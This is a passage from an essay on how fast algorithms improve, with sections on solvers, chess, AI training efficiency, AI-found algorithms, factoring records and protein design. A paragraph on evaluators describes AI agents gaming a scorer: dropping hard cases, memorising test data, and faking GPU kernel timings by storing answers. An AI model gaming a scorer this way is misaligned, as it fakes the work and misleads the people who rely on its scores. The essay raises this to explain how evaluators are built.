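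These averages cover only problems that the old solvers could finish. A widely used MIP collection contains 149 problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, and modern solvers handle many such problems within seconds. According to Koch and colleagues, a MIP problem typically goes from unsolvable to solved almost always because of better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem counts as easy, after which nearly all further gains come from hardware. An average taken mostly over easy problems will therefore understate the importance of software for problems at the limit of what solvers can handle. However, developers have tuned the newer solvers to the standard test collections, which may exaggerate their progress.

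### Chess and other fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records for SAT, games, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Where software and hardware gains could be separated, the software gains were about 50 to 100% as large as the hardware gains, so software supplied between a third and a half of the total.

Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, enough for an expected score of about 57% against the previous year's program. Grace estimated that roughly half of the gain came from hardware. Comparisons from around 2010 suggest that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 15 to 30 of the 50 points gained each year.

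Comparing versions of the program Rybka on equal hardware measures software's contribution more directly. Version 4.1 rated about 200 points above version 1.1, the strongest program of 2006, and would be expected to score about 76% against it. But nearly all of the improvement in the top ratings between 2006 and 2013 came in a single jump, so the rate of improvement in those years is a poor guide to the long-run rate.

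In other fields, it can be difficult to separate gains from better algorithms from gains from more computing. The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used for each record also grew about ten-thousandfold in two decades, and Grace could not determine how much of the progress came from better methods. In simulations of magnetic materials, algorithms brought a ten-million-fold gain between 1970 and 1995, compared with a thousandfold gain from computers, according to a report arguing for more spending on simulation. Given the report's purpose, the example may have been chosen because it was impressive.

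SAT competitions are less vulnerable to this kind of selection, because the organisers don't choose problems after seeing which ones solvers got faster at. Progress in the competitions was much slower, with solving times falling by 5 to 15% a year between 2007 and 2011. Solving times generally improved most on hard problems. In one group of randomly generated problems, nearly all those that had taken less than a second later took longer to solve.

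In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggests why software and hardware often improve at similar rates. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which take too much computation to explore until computers get faster. If so, some of the progress these studies attribute to software is an indirect effect of better hardware.

### The algorithms that train AI

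Learning algorithms have also improved quickly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Including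 published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

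Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimate that the switch to transformers cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes cut it by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

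The estimate for 2023 extrapolates very far from the experiments. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while leading models of 2023 had many billions, so a small error in the measured trend would change the result a lot. The estimate is also lower than the earlier one by a factor of 6.5, though better training data might explain part of the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

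If that finding holds, a single rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold saving over an ordinary transformer. If developers kept training such models with ever more computing but invented nothing new, their algorithms would make no progress relative to an ordinary transformer. They would still appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the scale increases. Forecasts such as *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assume steady gains over time whatever the scale, and would be too optimistic if computing stopped growing.

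*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of computing used for training. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because there is too little computing to exploit them. Raising *T* to 100 instead brings capability to 10,000. In a world like this, an AI that was brilliant at inventing learning algorithms would still have to wait for more computers.

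The paper also suggests a less restrictive explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were increasing the scale and looking for methods to suit it. With a fixed amount of computing, they might have looked for and found different improvements. The historical record doesn't show whether this is right, because the leading developers never stopped adding computing.

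### Why some algorithms stopped improving

Premise 3 holds only if algorithms have stopped improving because they are close to optimal. For some families, that is clearly true. Merge sort is within a few per cent of the lower bound for sorting by comparisons. Kadane's method has the best possible growth rate, because any correct method must read the whole list. A skipped entry could be a profit large enough to change the answer.

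Sherry and Thompson do not count how many families have reached such a limit. They suggest that the unimproved half may include optimal algorithms, problems that have received little attention, and problems that remain infeasible at the sizes considered. Only the optimal algorithms support premise 3. Progress slowed after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the known families, possibly because the remaining ideas are harder to find or because researchers moved on to approximate methods.

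LP has stalled twice without reaching a known limit, so a pause in progress is weak evidence that an algorithm cannot improve further. Bixby reported essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms after 2004, and a presentation from Gurobi (2017), the solver company he co-founded, still described little progress. According to the presentation, practitioners considered LP solved, although slow LP calculations were holding up about 2% of MIP problems. None of the leading solvers that Koch and colleagues examined in 2020 used graphics processors. Researchers have since built LP solvers that do, including cuPDLPx, which *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) cites.

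Experts made a similar misjudgement about AI. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who observed in 2012 that vision and language software tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. By 2017, AI Impacts had noted that progress in machine learning had sped up, and language models have since overtaken the systems Davis described.

Whether progress looks smooth depends partly on what people measure. Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent steps because they measured worst-case growth rates, which change only when somebody discovers a new method. Grace found fairly steady improvement over periods of several years because measures such as chess ratings and solvers' average times combine many small changes, though CPLEX's tenfold jump in 1998 and the switch to transformers stand out. A decade of little progress is therefore weak evidence that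 an algorithm has little room to improve, especially if few people were working on it.

When running time grows steeply with problem size, even the 50-fold speed-up in MIP lets a solver handle only slightly larger problems. The number of newly solvable problems is therefore often more informative than the average speed-up.

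## Algorithms found or improved by AI

Most of the gains described so far took people decades. Since 2022, AI systems have also been finding faster algorithms. This matters for the bottleneck argument because a cap set by today's algorithms rises when they improve. How far it rises depends on the size of the improvements, which differs enormously between fields.

### How an AI searches for algorithms

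The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It resembles the evolutionary programs that made Szabo sceptical, except that a language model writes the variations. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it works roughly as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate.
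2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles each new program, runs it and has the evaluator score it.
5. The best of the correct programs join the collection, and the loop starts again.

A system that kept only the highest-scoring program could get stuck on an idea that leads nowhere. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps some variety, for example by developing several separate populations of programs.

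The results can only be as good as the evaluator. Suppose a delivery company wants a better route planner, and its evaluator adds up the distance the vans would have driven on fifty past days. A program that drops the most remote customers will score well, and so will one that stores good routes for those fifty days. The company therefore has to reject plans that miss a customer, and it has to hold some days back for a final test. Scoring also has to be quick. At one second per test, one computer can try 86,400 programs a day, but if each test took a week of real driving, the company could try only 52 a year.

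Specifying what counts as a valid answer can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system reliably progressed towards valid solutions.

The software company Cursor tested AI agents on 235 kernels, the small routines that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors (GPUs). Its scoring system compares each kernel's running time with the fastest the chip could physically achieve. It rejects anything faster, because an agent can beat that limit only by cheating, for instance by storing answers instead of calculating them. This check doesn't catch cheating that produces a physically possible time.

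More recent coding agents can write, test and revise algorithms themselves. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) gives agents, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, an editor, a compiler and evaluation tools, and has them improve routing and scheduling algorithms. The agents work without a separate evolutionary program but still need the evaluation tools.

### Matrix multiplication

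A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and most of the calculation inside a language model consists of multiplying matrices. Take two matrices with two rows each, the first with rows *a b* and *c d*, the second with rows *e f* and *g h*. Their product has four entries: *ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*, *ce* + *dg* and *cf* + *dh*. Calculating these directly takes eight multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method takes seven:

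- *M*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- *M*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- *M*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- *M*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- *M*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- *M*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- *M*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The second entry is *M*₃ + *M*₅, because *a*(*f* − *h*) + (*a* + *b*)*h* = *af* + *bh*. The saving comes from reusing products. *M*₅ is also part of the first entry, and *M*₃ is also part of the last.

Saving one multiplication matters because *a* to *h* can themselves be matrices. To multiply two large matrices, we cut each into four blocks, apply the seven formulas, and compute each of the seven smaller products in the same way. Doubling the number of rows then requires 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8 times, so the number of multiplications grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about *n*²·⁸¹.

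Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to use only 47 in arithmetic that has just 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind set up the search as a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication and the goal is to finish in the fewest moves. AlphaTensor learned to play it much as its predecessors had learned chess and Go.

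In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications and works for ordinary numbers, though its formulas use complex numbers (those involving the square root of −1). It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods through small numerical adjustments.

The table shows what each method would need if a program kept splitting two matrices of 4,096 rows until it reached single numbers.

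| Method | Basic step | Exponent | Multiplications for 4,096 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 for 2-by-2 | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | 7 for 2-by-2 | 2.807 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 for 4-by-4 | 2.792 | 12.2 billion |
| AlphaTensor (0 and 1 only) | 47 for 4-by-4 | 2.777 | 10.8 billion |

AlphaEvolve's method saves about 12% over Strassen's in this calculation, but real programs stop splitting the matrices much earlier, because the extra additions and data movement soon take longer than the multiplications they replace. Replacing two rounds of Strassen's method with one round of the new method saves one multiplication in 49, or 2%. Most software doesn't even use Strassen's method, because chip designers have built their hardware around the direct method.

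People and conventional programs soon equalled the AI's results or had reached them first. About a month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method without complex numbers. For 5-by-5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the 93-multiplication record that Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole had set earlier in 2025 with a conventional search program. By October 2025, the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) had matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

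By 2024, theorists had reached a much lower exponent, about 2.371, but only with the impractically large constants mentioned earlier. If the November 2026 proof about the newest exponent settles what arithmetic methods can achieve, any further improvement must come from reducing those constants.

### Savings in Google's own computing

AlphaEvolve's practical gains have come from less famous problems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication kernels, circuit design and compiler output among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google published figures for several of them in 2025.

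AlphaEvolve's broadest gain was in scheduling. A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, leaving them idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for matching jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but hardware has improved by 41% a year, which is enough to produce the same gain in about a week.

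AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrices into pieces that suit the chip. This made one kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve made a separate routine, FlashAttention, up to 32.5% faster.

These savings help build the next AI model, which might then find more of them. But this feedback loop is weak if each round cuts training time by only 1%, since halving it would take 69 rounds. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve cut the engineering time needed to optimise a kernel from months to days. That may matter more than the 1% saving, because companies need new kernels for every new chip and model design.

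### Speeding up code that people already use

Sorting algorithms already use nearly as few comparisons as possible, but a processor also spends time moving data. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for shorter sequences of machine instructions to sort very small lists, a step that larger sorting routines repeat many times. Its routines were up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Developers added them to a standard library for the programming language C++, so millions of programs now use them.

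AlgoTune is a benchmark that measures how well language models can speed up code of this kind across many fields. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its 154 tasks include compressing files, encrypting data and solving optimisation problems. The model edits a program, times it and checks that its outputs are correct, within a fixed budget. The benchmark compares the fastest correct version with a reference program that uses popular libraries such as SciPy.

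The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups, which gives little credit for a few spectacular results. If a model makes one task 100 times faster and leaves nine unchanged, the ordinary average speed-up is 10.9, but the harmonic mean is only

10 / (9 × 1 + 1/100) ≈ 1.11.

This choice is sensible if all ten tasks originally took equally long, because the total time then falls by only about 10%.

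Scores from October 2026 are modest by this measure. *SEDIMA* (2026), which adds a memory of earlier runs to evolutionary search, reports a score of 1.67 for one version of its system on the first 20 tasks, averaged over five language models. Many low-level routines stayed close to 1, as we would expect of heavily optimised code under premise 3. Some tasks in graph theory, optimisation and control became much faster.

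"Water filling", one of the tasks with a large speed-up, suggests why. The task is to divide a fixed amount of transmission power among radio channels with different levels of noise. A general-purpose optimisation library can do this, but engineers have known a much simpler method for decades. It treats the noise levels as the uneven floor of a tank and the power as water poured in. With 5 units of power and noise levels of 1, 2 and 6, the surface settles at 4, so the channels get 3, 2 and 0 units. A program that calculates the water level directly avoids nearly all the computation that the general library does.

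In a case like this, the gain comes from replacing the program people use with an algorithm that was already known. Premise 3 does not rule out such gains. If civilisation often uses algorithms much worse than the best known ones, a general AI could gain an advantage by using the best known algorithm for every task, even if nobody ever discovers a new one.

Other benchmarks use large software projects and compare the models with expert developers. In *GSO*, for example, the model o4-mini made the image library Pillow count the pages of a TIFF file about 4.2 times as fast. The old code loaded each page in turn, which took on the order of *n*² steps for *n* pages. The model's code followed the markers that show where each page begins, which takes about *n* steps. In failed attempts, models tried to parallelise operations that Python cannot run in parallel, or gave up after concluding that the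 numerical library NumPy was already optimised. Specialists in linear programming drew much the same conclusion in the 1980s.

Those examples come from 2025 models, and recent scores are incomplete. In June 2026, LLM Stats reported that MiniMax M3 scored 0.348 on SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark where a score of 1 means matching the expert's speed-up. It listed no other models, so we can't tell from this listing how well the strongest systems do.

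Comparing AI methods only with each other can be misleading, as route planning shows. *AlgoEvo* (2026) describes a system whose routing rules beat the best rival AI designs by 4 to 7%, using only about 35 of 500 allowed trials. For the travelling salesman problem, its rule also beat the simple method of always visiting the nearest unvisited city by 12.3%. On randomly placed cities, however, that simple method typically produces tours about 25% longer than the shortest tour. A rule that is 12.3% better would still produce tours about 10% too long, while the best existing solvers usually get within a small fraction of 1%. These quick rules are useful where a full solver is too slow, but they do not improve on the best routes that existing solvers can find.

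### The factoring records

In September 2026, two people working with AI agents broke the record for factoring an RSA number twice in 16 days. RSA encryption relies on a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991, the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and the difficulty of those still unsolved is a good measure of the state of the art. According to *Integer Factoring Records*, the previous record was RSA-250, a 250-digit (829-bit) number that Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored in February 2020.

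The leading method, the general number field sieve, looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. A small example with 1,649 shows the idea:

- 41² = 1,681, which leaves a remainder of 32.
- 43² = 1,849, which leaves a remainder of 200.
- Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
- 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
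- The difference 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

To factor a large number, a program first chooses polynomials that will keep the remainders small. It then collects billions of useful relations like those in the first two lines, a step called sieving. Finally, it uses linear algebra to find a combination of these relations that produces a square.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on September 3. Cognition's coding agent Devin helped him write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. Lu at first explained so little that Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reported on September 4 that he seemed to have used no AI. He published a technical account on September 9, which kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU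 a AI agenti* summarises for the Czech technology site Root.cz.

The work consisted of moving the most demanding parts of CADO-NFS, an open-source program for the number field sieve, to GPUs. Lu used no new factoring algorithm. Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and the final matrix had 656 million rows. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days over about two weeks, and sieving used more than three quarters of that GPU time. Lu put the equivalent cost at $414,000, although the job ran on spare computing capacity. He estimated that the new code made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods.

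On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored that 896-bit number with Claude. He too had the AI adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). It again ran on idle machines, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The website *Is RSA broken?* also lists the 895-bit RSA-270 among the numbers factored in 2026, and describes all three as "faster engineering, not a math break".

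To see how far such engineering can go, we need to know how the work grows. For a number *N*, the number field sieve takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps, leaving out lower-order terms. The next table applies this formula to larger keys, starting from Weis's 30 GPU-years.

| Key size | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years with the same software |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
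| 1,024 bits | about 30 | about 900 |
| 2,048 bits | about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 10¹² |

An organisation with 10,000 similar GPUs could provide 900 GPU-years in about a month, if memory and linear algebra posed no extra difficulty. Weis therefore considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets. Keys of 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, are far too large to factor. Near the current record, making factoring ten times cheaper adds only about 80 bits to the largest number anyone can factor on the same budget.

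The records are good evidence that a widely shared algorithm can run far below its potential for years. Factoring experts had the same public software, and GPUs were already common when they set the 2020 record, but the skilled labour to rewrite a complicated program for different hardware had been scarce. It is unclear how much of the tenfold gain is due to the agents, because nobody has measured how long Lu or Weis would have taken to do the same rewrite without them.

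### New ideas and better engineering

Better engineering usually cuts an algorithm's running time by only a constant factor, and the hardware eventually limits further gains. A new idea can change how fast the running time grows with the size of the problem, so the speedup has no such limit. AI has now produced both kinds of improvement, but the largest practical gains and the deepest ideas have mostly come from different projects.

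Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, adapted the counting method behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove a new upper limit on how long factoring takes. Previously, the fastest method that makes no random choices and has a fully proven running time took about *N*^(1/5) steps. The new method's exponent shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. This is a major theoretical advance, but it doesn't break any cryptographic keys. The number field sieve was already much faster in practice than the old method. For an 896-bit number, *N*^(1/5) is about 2¹⁷⁹, while the formula for the sieve gives about 2⁸². People can use the sieve without a complete proof that it will be fast, because they can check its answer with one multiplication.

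Slashdot's *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* summarises a New York Times report that Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for internet traffic, and on HAWK, an experimental system designed to withstand quantum computers. One attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than the methods people had developed. No encryption standard in current use was at risk. Even if a thousandfold speed-up carried over to full AES, it would only be equivalent to shortening the key by about 10 bits, and the shortest AES key has 128 bits.

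Google DeepMind's agents improved attacks on systems closer to those people still use. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys themselves, using fewer resources than before. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

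Szabo's forecast of where evolutionary search would succeed has held up well so far, but programs can now score a wider range of things. AlphaEvolve's evaluators measure how a program performs on test cases. Lean can check a proof that an algorithm works on every possible input. A delivery company still has no comparable check on whether drivers will follow a route or customers will accept a parcel locker. It could build a simulator, but somebody would have to find out how drivers and customers behave, and the search would exploit any errors in the simulator.

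## General models against specialised systems on the same task

Premise 2 of the bottleneck argument is that a general reasoner cannot outdo specialised algorithms at their own tasks, and Szabo expected specialised systems to win in the market for much the same reason. General and specialised systems have now attempted the same tasks in several fields. Specialised systems still win easily at chess, but they have lost their lead in olympiad mathematics.

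### Chess

Until 2017, the strongest chess programs came from decades of work on chess alone. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, searched tens of millions of positions a second and scored each with a formula its developers had written and tuned by hand. That December, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and trained a neural network on the results. AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second. Critics objected that the match used an old version of Stockfish with awkward settings. In a later 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

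AlphaZero's chess network was a specialised algorithm produced by a fairly general training method. The network could do nothing but play chess, and DeepMind used 5,000 of its own AI chips to generate the practice games. People often describe AlphaZero's win at chess as a general system beating a specialist because the same method also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

In 2020 Stockfish's developers borrowed the idea by adding a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. A chess move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The new version won about ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. By 2024 the developers had removed the hand-written formula.

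Today's language models are far more general than AlphaZero but far worse at chess. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates the models' strength from games against each other and against programs of known strength. The models choose their own moves.

| Model | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
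| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |

Gemini's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the international scale, the level of a strong club player. Because it is based on only 13 games, it could be off by 200 points either way. Chess strength is only loosely related to general ability. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at high effort rated no higher than a program that moves at random, while a model from 2023 came close to some of the best current ones.

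Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of 3,653 on a computer-chess list in March 2026, according to *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026). This list and Gemini's rate different groups of players, so we can't measure the gap by subtracting one rating from the other. But even if the gap were only 1,000 points, Gemini would score on average about one point in 300 games against Stockfish.

Illegal moves are part of the problem. If 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it has about a 52% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. Gemini's chance is about 8%. An engine keeps the board in memory and generates only legal moves.

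Reasoning about moves in text is also expensive. If a cloud processor core costs 5 cents an hour, Stockfish uses about 0.06 cents of computing in a 40-move game at one second a move, and plays far above any human. Gemini's 35 cents is over 600 times as much. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token performs about 200 billion operations to write one word fragment. Stockfish can examine around a million positions a second on one core, using a few thousand processor cycles for each. A model that calls Stockfish only needs to write out the position once and read the answer.

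Networks of the kind used in language models can, however, learn chess. DeepMind trained a fairly small one, with 270 million parameters, on positions that Stockfish had scored. It chooses moves without search, and *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* gives its rating as 2,895. Developers of general models could presumably include much more training of this kind, but they have little reason to while Stockfish is free.

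### Olympiad mathematics

In mathematics, specialised systems were the first to approach the level of the best school-age contestants, and general models overtook those systems within about a year.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a language model trained only on geometry with a program that works out everything that follows from a diagram by fixed rules. When the program got stuck, the language model suggested an addition to the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it might suggest marking the midpoint of the third side. Joining that point to the opposite corner makes two triangles with matching sides, so their angles match too. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

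Later that year, an improved version and a second system, AlphaProof, attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which contestants under 20 try to solve six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check every attempt and the system could learn from the ones that worked. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. Together the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. One solution took them three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

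At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that its model had used no tools, and credited general-purpose training and more computing when answering, rather than task-specific methods. VentureBeat reported that the olympiad's organisers officially graded Google's entry.

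Customers could not use these models. When researchers gave the same problems to publicly available models, none scored more than 13 points, six short of a bronze medal, Gizmodo reported. A sceptic in 2025 could reasonably have said that general models matched the specialists only with an unusual amount of help.

That objection held for about a year. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, and only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). In an informal test, the investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics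 start-up Axiom Math, and said that all four scored 42. Axiom Math's result suggests that specialised systems have lost their lead but not fallen behind. The olympiad can't show whether general or specialised systems are now better, because 42 is the maximum score.

General models therefore no longer need a specialised prover for problems of this kind, so premise 2 clearly fails here. But they still use a specialised *checker*. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Even a very low error rate is too high for checking proofs. If a model judges each step of a proof correctly 99.99% of the time, and the proof has 10,000 steps, its chance of judging them all correctly is only about 37%. Lean applies the same fixed rules to every step, so it doesn't get less reliable as the proof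 gets longer.

### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body. To design a small protein that does this, called a binder, researchers usually run three kinds of specialised model in turn. The first, such as RFdiffusion, generates a shape that fits the target. The second chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. The third predicts how the chain will fold and bind, so researchers can discard poor candidates before paying for laboratory tests.

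OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes how GPT-6.2, a general model, was given the structures of five targets and designed binders for them by reasoning and writing code. In one case, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the model first proposed how a binder and its target might interact, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. It created the shapes without calling a specialised model, but specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped to choose which candidates to test.

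The company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but the two studies used partly different targets, and the choice of target strongly affects the hit rate. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits for one target, IL-17A, and one for another, TrkA. The three targets that both studies used gave nine of GPT-6.2's 35 hits. So a general model can do this job to some extent, but the laboratory results don't show it doing better than a specialist from 2023. They also measure GPT-6.2 and its specialised helpers together.

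OpenAI's models look stronger in tests on a computer, as the figures reported by oaoage show.

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a required overall fold | 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
| Fit a small molecule into a protein | 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |

The 43.7% result came from an unreleased research model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing three-dimensional structures. OpenAI also warned that the models might have memorised some of the test material, and they remained weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. Memorisation is less of a concern in the laboratory tests. In a second laboratory task, GPT-6.2 rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that touch the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. That task starts from a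 known structure, so it is probably easier than designing a binder from scratch.

Anthropic tried the other approach, in which the general model runs the specialised programs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which Claude models received little more than the names of the targets, a cloud computing account and a long set of instructions. Claude read about each target, chose where on its surface the designed proteins should bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, and ranked 30 designs for each target. Two outside laboratories then tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound. Of those Claude had ranked first, 49% bound.

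The computing budget was $10,000 for a 24-hour campaign against one target and $50,000 for a 48-hour campaign against 14 targets. In the 14-target format, the better of the two models, Mythos Preview, had a hit rate of 26.7%, or roughly 104 binders at about $480 of computing each. Its hit rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but the computing cost per binder roughly doubled. These figures exclude laboratory work. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, guesses that testing cost at least another $100,000.

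Horsman's title fairly describes the result. Claude had learned to run programs that protein designers already use, not to generate binders by itself, and Anthropic helped it do so with about 16,000 words of instructions. About a third of them covered the science. The rest covered pacing the budget, delegating to other agents, checking their results and reporting. Anthropic had revised those parts over several trial campaigns until Claude could work for two days without losing track of its work.

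Still, managing the same kind of tools well seemed to make a difference. In an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1, 9 of 245 entries designed from scratch bound to it, compared with 28 of the 90 binders Claude designed later. Claude's best binder held on about eleven times as tightly as the winning entry when a laboratory measured both together. Part of this lead may come from Claude's reading list, which included reports and results from earlier design competitions.

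### Where specialists still lead

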